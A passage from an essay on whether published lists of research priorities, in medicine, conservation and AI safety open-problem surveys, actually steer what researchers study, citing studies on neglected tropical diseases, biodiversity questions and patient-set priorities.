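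The World Health Organization's list of neglected tropical diseases has a higher profile than any of these. According to *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries*, the list helps people argue for research money. But being listed can't explain why African sleeping sickness received twice as much research funding as lymphatic filariasis or schistosomiasis, since all three are on the list.

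### A hundred questions about conservation

Ecologists have a closer equivalent to the AI surveys. In 2009, a group of conservation scientists and practitioners published 100 questions whose answers would do most to protect the world's biodiversity. By July 2016, other works had cited the list 229 times, and 70 of those citations (31%) used it to justify research on a listed topic. Those 70 citations may be more than ritual, but they don't show that the list prompted the research, because the medical researchers also justified studies they had already planned.

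In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues examined which questions had received attention. They asked 222 people to rate the relevance of ten randomly chosen questions each, and estimated research effort from the number of review articles on each question since 2009. The correlation between relevance and effort was 0.29, so relevance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in effort. Twenty-one questions, several of them about fresh water, scored above average on relevance but below average on effort. Because all 100 questions were on the list, the study can't show whether listing helped, but it suggests that listing a question is far from enough to get people to study it.

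### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difference is who writes the lists. Patients often want research that researchers don't want to do. *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* describes a study of arthritis of the knee in which patients and clinicians showed little enthusiasm for drug trials, although most published treatment studies were drug trials. AI surveys are written mainly by researchers for other researchers, who should find the problems more appealing. Listed AI problems may therefore get more work than those in a patients' Top 10, but they would also have got more work without being listed.

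AI researchers can also act on a list more easily. A clinical trial needs patients, ethical approval and usually a large grant, whereas a student with a rented computer can attempt some AI safety questions within weeks. Lists in medicine seem to lead to new work mainly through funders, but in AI safety, newcomers who haven't chosen a topic may matter more. Anwar and colleagues had these readers in mind. The medical interviews provide little evidence about such people, because researchers who apply for grants usually have plans already.

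The lesson about specific questions probably applies to AI safety surveys too. "Improve adversarial robustness" is about as vague as "cardiovascular diseases" and gives readers little to act on. The surveys' narrower questions have a better chance of prompting work, and it would also be easier to tell whether anyone had answered them.

Data like medicine's would be hard to collect in AI safety, which has no record of abandoned experiments comparable to the unpublished studies in trial registries. But interviews like those by Staley and colleagues would be easy to repeat. Someone could ask a few dozen doctoral students in AI safety how they chose their topics, and what they would be working on if they had never read an open-problem survey.
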